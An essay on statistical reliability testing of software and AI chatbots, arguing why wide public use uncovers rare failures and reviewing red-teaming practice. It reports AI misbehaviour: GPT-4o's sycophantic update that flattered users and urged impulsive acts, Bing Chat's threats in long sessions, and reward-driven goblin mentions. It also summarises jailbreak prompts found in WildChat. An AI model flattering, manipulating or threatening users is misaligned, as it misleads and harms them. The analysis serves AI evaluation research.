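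Several security researchers responded that testers should build better fuzzers instead of buying more machines. A fuzzer designed around a program's input format can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to reach, so how often a bug appears depends on who or what chooses the inputs.

### What happened after programmers fixed the bugs

Decades earlier, reliability engineers had noticed a similar law in large programs. When programmers remove each bug as it appears, the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to one over the total testing time, so a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures. This was puzzling because the chance that any single bug survives testing falls exponentially, which is much faster.

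Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained the puzzle by adding up the failure rates of many bugs, some common and some rare. Testing quickly removes the common bugs, but the rare ones keep the total rate from falling exponentially. They derived a failure rate of about *k*/*t* after *t* tests, where *k* is a constant that depends on the quality of the code and the range of the tests. This law corresponds to the even spread of rates, with *k* equal to *c*/2.3.

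After *n* uses, a mode with rate *p* contributes *p* × e^(−*np*) to the residual failure rate on average, which is at most 1/(2.718*n*) for any *p*. A system that starts with *N* modes therefore has an expected residual failure rate of at most *N*/(2.718*n*), however its rates are spread. *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* (Bloomfield and Guerra, 2002) used this limit, which Bishop and Bloomfield had derived earlier, to predict the reliability of safety-critical software from an estimate of its remaining faults. After a million uses, the equal-rates system in the table is exactly at the limit, with 37 failures per million.

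The limit is only useful if someone can estimate *N*. In the steep spread, rare modes are practically endless, so the limit is almost uninformative, and the failure rate falls more slowly than one over time. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether real software follows the even spread or the steep one.

The best-known measurements come from Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of the design errors that customers reported in IBM's software from 1975 to 1980. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) reports Adams's main finding that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures customers saw, while a third caused failures so rarely that they had practically no effect. *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (Linger) gives similar figures, with under 3% of errors causing nearly two-thirds of reported failures and failure rates spanning about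 four orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that about a third of the *faults* caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, gives the same interval, 60,000 months, but applies it to a third of customers' *reports*. The version about faults is more plausible, because if 2% of the faults have rates hundreds or thousands of times higher, the rarest third could hardly produce a third of all failures.

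A fault that shows up about once in 5,000 years on one machine will show up about once a year across 5,000 installations running the software around the clock.

Brady and his co-workers compared their law with Adams's data. The data matched the even spread among the rarer bugs. The number of bugs rose more sharply with rarity among the more common ones, at the same rate as in the steep spread. On this reading, new bugs in a large program keep turning up quickly at first, and only later turn up slowly and steadily.

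A table in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, which covers a command and control system in testing, fits the early period. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew 11.7 times, from 6,380 units to 74,364. The average time between failures grew 3.6 times, from 289 units to 1,054, close to the 3.4 times that the steep spread predicts. It would have grown 11.7 times if the failure rate had fallen in inverse proportion to total running time. This is only one system, and the times between failures are estimates from a statistical model.

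Another experiment supports the even spread. Researchers ran a program repeatedly with fresh random inputs and corrected each error as it appeared. *Software reliability* reports that the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of corrections. The even spread gives the same pattern, since with *c* = 10 every ten repairs make the remaining failures ten times rarer.

Much of this literature relies on Adams's data. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, called Adams's data set tiny, but also one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had usage figures because it charged customers by machine usage. Most collections of bug reports lack such figures, so nobody can tell whether a product with few reports has few bugs or few users.

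### More users, but not always more reliability

Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* uses the one-over-time law to explain why outside testers matter. A company may have dozens of staff test a product for months, then give a trial version to tens of thousands of outsiders who lack access to the code. Even if that makes each bug a hundred times harder for them to find, their combined effort soon far exceeds that of the staff.

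Anderson also gave a reason to doubt that the number of users alone determines reliability. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as GNU/Linux, so the law would suggest it should be 10 to 20 times as reliable. Yet both had about fifty reported security holes a year. He suspected that the Linux code was better to begin with, or that its users were better at finding and reporting problems. Either would break the simple link between the number of users and the amount of effective testing.

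The law also assumes that the developer fixes a bug the first time it appears. According to Anderson, Adams found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Under the even spread, waiting for the eighth occurrence makes the residual failure rate eight times as high. A developer who waits that long and has a million uses is left with the same failure rate as one who has 125,000 uses and fixes each bug the first time it appears.

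However, use by real customers finds the common failures first, without anyone having to predict which ones they are. Tests that imitate customer use tend to reveal faults in order of their failure rate, so the first repairs do the most good. Tests designed to exercise every part of the code find common and rare faults in no particular order. Linger reports that testing by expected usage was more than 20 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures. He had an interest in the method, since he worked at an IBM centre that taught it, but the principle that common failures appear first follows from the discovery curve.

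### What carries over to AI

The discovery formula applies to any system that fails at random across its uses, including a chatbot that chooses its words at random. Böhme considers tests that pass nine times out of ten and then fail for no obvious reason, and argues that the statistics still work if the chance of each outcome stays the same and the outcomes are independent. The failure rate *p* averages over both people's requests and the model's random choices. The formula is harder to apply to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, because past uses then affect later ones.

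Deciding what counts as one failure mode is a bigger difficulty. A programmer can usually trace a crash to particular lines of code, and two crashes with the same cause are one bug, but an AI model has no such lines. Suppose that in a million uses a chatbot gives 100 wrong doses, each for a different medicine. If the developer treats them as one failure mode, it has appeared 100 times, no mode has appeared exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. If each medicine counts separately, 100 modes have appeared once, and the estimate is 100 in a million. Both calculations are correct, but the first covers new kinds of mistake and the second covers wrong doses for medicines outside those 100. A developer has to choose the categories before counting and keep to them.

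The categories can be based on severity. Brady and colleagues note that their law applies to any class of bug, such as those that could kill people, as long as the definition stays consistent and the class contains enough bugs. The value of *c* may be much smaller for severe failures than for all failures. If each tenfold step of rarity contains only one life-threatening failure mode, growth from a million uses to a billion would reveal about three more.

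The estimates also cover only failures that someone can recognise. Böhme points out that a fuzzer may trigger a security hole that no check detects, so the statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of hole that the checks can detect.

Repairs raise the most serious doubt about applying the one-over-time law to AI. Even in conventional software, they often go wrong. Hatton cites Adams's finding that one correction in seven was itself faulty. At that rate, a developer who fixed the 43 failure modes found in the first million uses of the even-spread system would introduce about six new faults. Linger adds that the worst errors usually came from fixes to other errors, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do.

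A software repair typically changes a few lines, but retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour on requests unrelated to the original problem, so it can bring back old failure modes as well as create new ones. One returning mode can undo a lot of progress. In the even-spread system after a million uses, all the unfound modes together cause about four failures per million uses. If retraining brings back one old mode that affects one use in 100,000, that mode alone adds ten failures per million.

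Developers can guard against old failures by saving the prompts that caused them and rerunning those prompts after each update, much as software companies rerun automated tests. They have no saved prompts for new failure modes, so they have to find those through fresh use. Anderson expects new code to cause most of the failures in mature software, and he describes a rough balance in which each release adds about as much unreliability as bug-fixing has removed since the last one. Replacing an AI model is a much larger change than adding a feature to an operating system, and could easily add more unreliability than bug-fixing has removed.

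Even with an unchanged model, progress is uneven across subjects. Suppose people ask a chatbot about tax a thousand times as often as about beekeeping, and the model began with equally many faults in each subject, with the same spread of rates. Tax has then had a thousand times as much testing, so under the one-over-time law a beekeeping question is a thousand times as likely to go wrong as a tax question. Both subjects therefore produce the same number of failures each day. Brady and colleagues derived the same result for programs, where parts that run rarely contribute about as much to the total failure rate as parts that run often, because they have had less testing.

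## Why does the variety of users matter as well as their number?

A developer learns much less from ten million messages sent by 2,000 employees than from ten million sent by a million members of the public. People tend to use a chatbot in similar ways each time, so another message from the same person usually adds less information than a message from someone new. Some failures also depend on a rare circumstance, such as the user taking a medicine with a local brand name, and a small group may include nobody in that circumstance.

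### What repeated use by the same people is worth

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients from the same practice. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, examined 112 characteristics of patients at 73 practices in and around Vermont. Whether a patient had received a routine kidney test on time depended heavily on the practice, so two patients from one practice gave the researchers less information than two from different practices.

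The *intra-cluster correlation*, *r*, is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between groups. For AI, each person's uses form a group. If *r* is 0, one person's uses are no more alike than strangers' uses. If *r* is 1, they all turn out the same way, and a second use by that person adds nothing. If *n* uses come from people who contribute *m* uses each, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

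The divisor, called the design effect, comes from adding up the variance in one person's *m* uses. Independent uses would contribute *m* units of variance. When uses tend to go wrong together, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds another *r* units, for a total of *m* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The design effect is the factor in the outer parentheses. For the kidney test, *r* was 0.288 and the average practice had about 120 patients, so the design effect was about 35 and the 8,808 patients provided about as much information as 250 independent ones.

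The table applies the formula to ten million messages.

| | 2,000 staff | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per person (*m*) | 5,000 | 10 |
| Effective sample size if *r* = 0.1 | 20,000 | 5.3 million |
| Effective sample size if *r* = 0.02 | 99,000 | 8.5 million |

More messages from the same staff add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of people divided by *r*. If *r* is 0.1, the limit for 2,000 people is 20,000, and they almost reach it after 5,000 messages each.

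The values of *r* in the table are guesses. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, and the median in the Vermont study was 0.0185, but these figures come from education and medicine. For AI, *r* will also differ between failure modes. A random glitch that is equally likely to affect anyone has an *r* of 0, so ten million staff messages count as ten million independent tests. If a failure affects only a small group of people, *r* is close to the failure rate within that group. For example, a failure that appears in a tenth of the group's uses has an *r* of about 0.1.

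Uneven use reduces the effective sample size further. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34% of the English conversations involved fiction. But 2% of the people asking for fiction accounted for more than 80% of those conversations, and some requested variations of one story for months. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%.

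Suppose a million people sent ten million messages, and the correlation between messages from the same person was *r* = 0.1. If 2% of those people sent 80% of the messages, the effective sample size would be about 300,000, compared with 5.3 million if everyone sent ten. Analysts can recover some of the loss by giving heavy users less weight.

Each person also tends to phrase requests in similar ways over time. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users. On a scale where 0 means identical wording, successive requests from one person differed by 0.08 to 0.11, and requests from different people differed by about 0.156. Regular users settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five conversations, but they kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate. Long use by the same people should therefore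 keep exposing new failures that depend on the task, but soon stop exposing new ones that depend on phrasing.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024. The complexity of each person's messages rose by only 6 to 10%, and people pursued 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users arrived with different habits. This narrowing in individual use is compatible with OpenAI's finding that people double the number of tasks they have tried within six months, because a cumulative count across 53 categories can rise even while someone's day-to-day use narrows.

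### Whether anyone can trigger the failure

The effective sample size indicates how close a measured failure rate is likely to be to the true rate. It does not give the chance of discovering a failure, which can depend on whether the group includes someone whose use would reveal it.

Suppose a failure occurs only for people with a circumstance that one person in 10,000 has, and then in a tenth of their messages. Among a million users, about 100 have that circumstance. If everyone sends ten messages, those 100 people send about 1,000, and the failure occurs about 100 times.

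Two thousand people drawn at random have an 18% chance of including anyone with the circumstance, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 is about 0.18. In the other 82% of cases, the developer could collect ten million messages without seeing the failure once. If the group includes one such person, that person's 5,000 messages will produce about 500 failures, and the failure will look five times as common as it is. The average over all possible groups is still 100 failures, but almost no group would produce close to that number.

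The rule of three works here if it is applied to people instead of messages. To have a 95% chance of including someone with a circumstance that affects one person in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 randomly chosen people. About 30 messages from that person would then give a 95% chance of triggering this failure.

A developer's staff are not a random sample of users. If a failure occurs only in circumstances that none of them are in, they will never encounter it through their own use, no matter how many messages they send. For example, no company employs 12-year-olds, and few employees ask their own company's chatbot for advice on hiding a problem from that company. Testers can imitate people unlike themselves, but only if they think of doing so.

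### How the public differs from testers

Language is the best-documented difference among users. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest since 2023. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) reports that red-teamers work disproportionately in English and links this to differences in safety between languages. Translating English test prompts only partly solves this, because the false claims that circulate vary by culture as well as by language. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a practitioner described a model that could be "really safe" with one language but vulnerable when a sentence switched between several.

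Age affects what people ask about. In India, the share of ChatGPT conversations about finance and earning was 3 to 23 percentage points higher among people aged 36 and over than among those aged 18 to 25, according to *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026). OpenAI's June figures leave out users under 18, so both staff use and those statistics provide little information about children.

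People in distress are especially unlikely to be testers, partly for ethical reasons. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans to provoke a model into insulting people like them. They screened applicants for trauma and turned away seven with symptoms such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness. This protected the applicants but excluded people who might have reacted to a chatbot in unusual ways. The public includes such people, and they may use a chatbot for months. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that small talk was the main category whose share grew as people used ChatGPT more.

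Testers also differ from the public in occupation. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% to more than 70% by July 2025, and programming made up a fairly small share of all messages. Testers, however, are often technical specialists. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most employees who do red-teaming have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics.

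Long conversations are uncommon but risky. In WildChat, 3.7% of conversations ran beyond ten exchanges, which is about 38,000 of roughly a million. Most practitioners in the 2026 interviews still studied single exchanges. According to research cited in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), models were about 71% more vulnerable to attack after five exchanges than after one, and up to 195% more vulnerable when the attacker also used a language other than English. These figures describe deliberate attacks, so they may not apply to ordinary long conversations.

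Connected tools greatly increase the number of circumstances in which an AI might fail. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, reported in June that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. If an agent can connect to 20 tools and each user chooses which to switch on, there are more than a million combinations. A small team of testers who share a standard set-up will try very few of them. Public datasets are little help, since the original WildChat collection ended in May 2024 and recorded conversations with a chatbot, without the connected tools agents now use.

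Users' intentions range from harmless to criminal. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages in WildChat as toxic. Of the messages that one of them flagged, it labelled nearly nine in ten as sexual. Both classifiers flagged only 3.7% of messages, but when Zhao and colleagues checked examples by hand, most of those that only one had flagged were toxic. Gupta and colleagues noticed that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention erotic content, and suggested that the companies might have put it in a broader category. A tester who relied on those reports would miss a common kind of use.

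Failures can also depend on several circumstances at once. If three unrelated features each occur in one conversation in 100, all three occur together in one in a million. A test set that covers each feature separately may contain no conversation with all three.

### How thinly real use is spread

Anthropic matches Claude conversations to a US government catalogue of work tasks. In January 2026, it reported over 3,000 tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations. If the others were equally common, each would account for about one conversation in 4,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would then miss nearly half of the tasks, and more if some of the others were rarer than the rest.

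By February, the share of the top ten had fallen to 19%. Anthropic (2026) attributed this partly to programmers moving to other products and partly to more casual users signing up. Newer users asked for help with tasks such as writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing party food. Longer-standing users were more likely to ask about AI research or raising money for a start-up, which sounds much more like the work of a developer's staff.

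Almost every work task in the February sample of a million conversations had appeared in earlier samples, which suggests that such samples now cover the catalogue's tasks reasonably well. But each task includes many different circumstances. For example, helping with a tax return counts as one task whether the person is a salaried nurse or a bankrupt farmer with income in two countries.

Two collections of chatbot conversations with similar numbers of users can cover very different uses. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. Judging by internet addresses, it has roughly 210,000 users and WildChat has roughly 205,000. English accounts for 78% of the exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% of those in WildChat.

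Zhao and colleagues also tested variety directly by training copies of one language model on different collections and measuring how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted two of the other collections better than any other copy not trained on those collections, which indicates that WildChat's prompts are more varied.

WildChat does not represent the general public well. Its host, Hugging Face, is a site for machine-learning developers. Hicke and Tomlinson found that programming took up 14.5% of conversations among WildChat's least active users and 5.1% among Copilot's least active users. Travel took up 0.6% and 3.2%, respectively. If developers use such collections to choose test prompts, or replay the conversations to new models, their tests will have the same biases.

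### Testing in proportion to real use

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's *operational profile* as its inputs and how often each occurs relative to the others. Testers choose cases in proportion to this profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue testing until a statistical model indicates that the failure rate is low enough. In the paper's example, a system had failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time while programmers fixed its faults. The model estimated the remaining rate at 0.85 failures an hour, with 95% confidence that it was below 1.47.

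The advantage of this method is that the result applies to the people who use the program, as long as the profile is right. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an example of the profile's effect. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten real requests resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, its overall score would be about 87%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 59%.

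The same paper lists what a profile for a chatbot would have to include, such as users' aims, languages, expertise and past conversations, the documents they supply, and how often these occur together. A developer's own records are incomplete because some important groups are small, privacy rules limit what the developer can link to a person, and the people who send feedback are not typical. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses profiles simulated from existing benchmarks and leaves deriving them from real use to future research. Wide public use therefore gives a developer both unusual inputs and a measure of how common they are, which a staff trial cannot provide.

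Testing in proportion to use can easily miss rare but dangerous cases. Suppose one message in 100,000 describes a medical emergency. A proportional test of 10,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing no such messages, so the chatbot could get an excellent score even if it mishandled every emergency.

Musa and Ackerman sort failures into classes by severity, so a developer can demand a lower failure rate for the worst ones. This doesn't solve the problem, because demonstrating a lower rate requires even more tests. They also state that finding the inputs that cause failures is outside the scope of reliability measurement, although the profile can help testers decide where to concentrate.

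Developers can instead test emergencies heavily and then adjust for how rare they are. If 50 of 1,000 emergency prompts produce dangerous answers, the failure rate within emergencies is 5%. Since emergencies are one message in 100,000, the rate across all use is about one in two million. This takes only 1,000 prompts, against several million for a proportional test, but the developer has to know that the circumstance exists and roughly how common it is.

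### Do more varied testers find different failures?

There is stronger evidence that different kinds of people judge the same answer differently than that they find different failures. Kim and colleagues report that, in earlier research, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. This affects which failures are found, because a tester who doesn't see an answer as harmful will not report it.

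Most safety datasets could not detect such differences, because only three to five people rate each conversation. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection built to detect them, with about 70 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations and about 120 for each of another 350. *GRASP* (2023) explains that, for the smaller set, researchers recruited 123 Americans in 12 roughly equal groups by age and ethnicity. A random group of three raters from that mix would have only a 23% chance of including anyone from a particular group, and a group of five would have a 35% chance.

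Kim and colleagues studied how 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul found AI failures. Graduates of these universities are stereotyped as inferior in South Korea, and the participants used their own experiences of discrimination to devise ways of drawing out biased answers. They also reported stress, although many felt empowered by the work. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether graduates of elite universities would have found fewer failures or different ones.

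Other evidence is indirect. *STAR* (2024) notes that red teams often lack demographic diversity even when organisers try to recruit widely, and that race, gender and region influence judgments of offensive content. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams had missed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed several red-teaming exercises and found that each exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It also found that a team's make-up could influence the results. A stronger test would give a mixed team and a uniform team the same number of attempts and count the distinct failures each found.

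Skill may matter more than numbers for some failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 American crowdworkers who tried to make chatbots misbehave. About 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. The researchers also estimated how effective each person was, separately from how many attacks they made, and found that some were particularly good at it. Because the data had been collected anonymously, the researchers could not check whether demographic background played a part.

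Suppose 50 skilled testers each make 40 attempts to cause a failure and succeed once in 20 tries. They will produce 100 failures from 2,000 attempts. If ordinary users meet the same failures once in 10,000 messages, they will need a million messages to produce as many.

Many attackers can also rely on the same few ideas. Zhao and colleagues identified seven prominent "jailbreak" prompts, texts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, in WildChat. People used them about 9,800 times, often copying them word for word from online sources. The prompt with the most users, 531, produced a flagged answer 16% of the time, while one with 45 users did so 71% of the time. For finding new kinds of attack, those 9,800 uses were little more useful than seven, and a handful of inventive testers could have contributed as much.

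Skilled testers have less of an advantage with failures that nobody is trying to cause. An expert attacker knows many ways to get forbidden content out of a model, but may know nothing about a Kazakh farmer's paperwork or the side effects of an uncommon medicine. Developers can also hire experts in farming and medicine and use automated searches to test more cases, but first they have to realise that those subjects need testing.

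## Which AI failures did public use bring to light?

Public use has exposed several well-documented AI failures. Some escaped testing because they were rare. Others were so common that a small trial would have revealed them if the developer had measured the right thing, and others happened only in settings the tests left out, such as very long conversations. The table sorts six cases by the main reason testing missed them.

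| Case | Who noticed | Time until the main fix | Main reason testing missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Expert testers, then users | Three days | Nobody measured it |
| Goblins in ChatGPT, from November 2025 | Users and staff | About four months | Nobody measured it |
| Bing Chat's behaviour in long conversations, February 2023 | Preview users and journalists | Same month | Tests lacked the setting |
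| Forgetfulness in Claude Code, March 2026 | Users | 15 days | Tests lacked the setting |
| Language switching in Codex, autumn 2025 | Users | About seven weeks | Rare in use |
| ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis, 2025 | Users, families and journalists | About seven months | Rare in use, and worse in long conversations |

### Common failures that nobody measured

The best-documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

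Before release, OpenAI ran fixed evaluation sets on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of people who keep the old one.

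The update's results on the evaluation sets and in the A/B test looked good. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that engineers had made many versions of the update and that one, called HH, stood out in the A/B test because people preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

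Only the hands-on testers had doubts, with some saying that the model felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI wrote that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about it. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the A/B test had gone well. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called this the company's biggest miss.

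OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no launch test for it. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, had a section against it, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

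OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together caused the sycophancy. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the combined changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

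A stranger example began in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its answers asked colleagues to include the word in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming, but use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4.

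The second investigation found that "Nerdy", an optional personality, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. In training, a reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, and the mentions had spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. This time, staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

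A single mention of goblins is harmless, so the failure was only that they appeared more often. Suppose one response in 10,000 mentioned goblins before the launch. After a 175% rise, a test of 3,000 prompts would produce an average of 0.8 such responses instead of 0.3, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of 100,000 responses would contain about 27 instead of 10. Public use supplied enough text to measure the increase once someone thought to count mentions of goblins.

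User complaints also exposed a more ordinary gap in Anthropic's testing. On 16 April 2026, the company added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The broader evaluations could have caught the problem before release, and Anthropic now runs a broad set for every change to these instructions.

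### Was the GPT-4o failure rare?

OpenAI has not published how often the April update flattered people, but the evidence strongly suggests that it did so often. A few expert testers sensed a problem with the model's general manner. If they held 500 conversations between them, a failure that affected one conversation in 10,000 would have had only a 5% chance of appearing even once.

The A/B test also suggests that flattery was common in HH's replies. A behaviour that appears in one reply in a million cannot noticeably change how often the average person returns to a chatbot, so if flattery was part of what people liked about HH, it must have been frequent among the small number of users who tried it. The inference is uncertain because the update also included other improvements that users may have preferred.

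OpenAI later measured sycophancy in A/B tests, the same kind of trial that had failed to reveal it, so the failure can appear without hundreds of millions of users. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports preliminary results from early tests, in which sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052.

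The GPT-4o case is therefore weak evidence that only mass use gives rare failures enough chances to occur. A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The case also supports the argument about variety less than it might seem to, because the A/B test was run on ordinary ChatGPT users and so already had some of the public's variety. The full release added attention, as some people set out to catch the model flattering them, posted the results and discussed them. The A/B test mainly recorded which replies people preferred and how they used the product.

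The large number of users still helped because it made up for the lack of a good sycophancy test. Suppose one user in 10,000 complained publicly about the flattery. A trial with 50,000 people would have led to five complaints, which the company could easily have overlooked, while 500 million users would have made 50,000. With a good test, a developer could have learned the same thing from the smaller trial.

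A test for sycophancy might not have been enough, however. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had such a test, but that its absence was only part of the problem. OpenAI already evaluated its models for hallucination and deception, but it used the results mostly to track progress, not to block launches. The managers who overruled their expert testers might also have overruled a poor sycophancy score, especially if the A/B test results still looked good.

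Public attention also worked much better against the sudden change than the gradual one. OpenAI reversed the sharp April change within days, but the version it restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Going further back would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding, so a milder form of the failure remained in the default chatbot.

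### Settings the tests lacked

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, as a limited preview in more than 169 countries. According to Microsoft (2023), the company had worked with GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, for months before the model's public release in March. Within days of the preview's launch, the chatbot was making threatening remarks and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

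After the first week of public use, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give responses outside its "designed tone" when provoked. Microsoft suggested this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied users' tone. Some sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment, and wrote that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab".

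Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, as Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* reported. The limit prevented the failure by ruling out the long conversations in which it happened, but it also ruled out harmless ones.

Microsoft said it learned about the trouble with long sessions from the preview, which suggests that its earlier tests focused on shorter ones. In WildChat, 3.7% of conversations run beyond ten exchanges. At that rate, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 98% chance of including at least one that long. Nobody could have sampled Bing's conversations this way before Bing had users, but the preview made it possible within a week, with far fewer people than use ChatGPT today.

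As with GPT-4o, the summary figures looked encouraging, with users giving 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up in that first week. People also reported failures unrelated to length. For example, Fortune (2023) described answers that put future events in the past tense and got basic questions about the current year wrong.

The Claude Code incident of 2026 included a much clearer example of a missing setting. The program normally keeps the model's reasoning during a task so that the model can refer back to it. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug instead cleared the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude remembered less and less of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive.

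The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. A test that runs for a few minutes never reaches the one-hour mark. Staff did use the tool for longer, but an internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

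Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it. The company did not say how many people the bug affected. It thanked users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online, saying they had made the fixes possible. A larger share of its staff will now use exactly the same version as the public, and the company will release riskier changes gradually.

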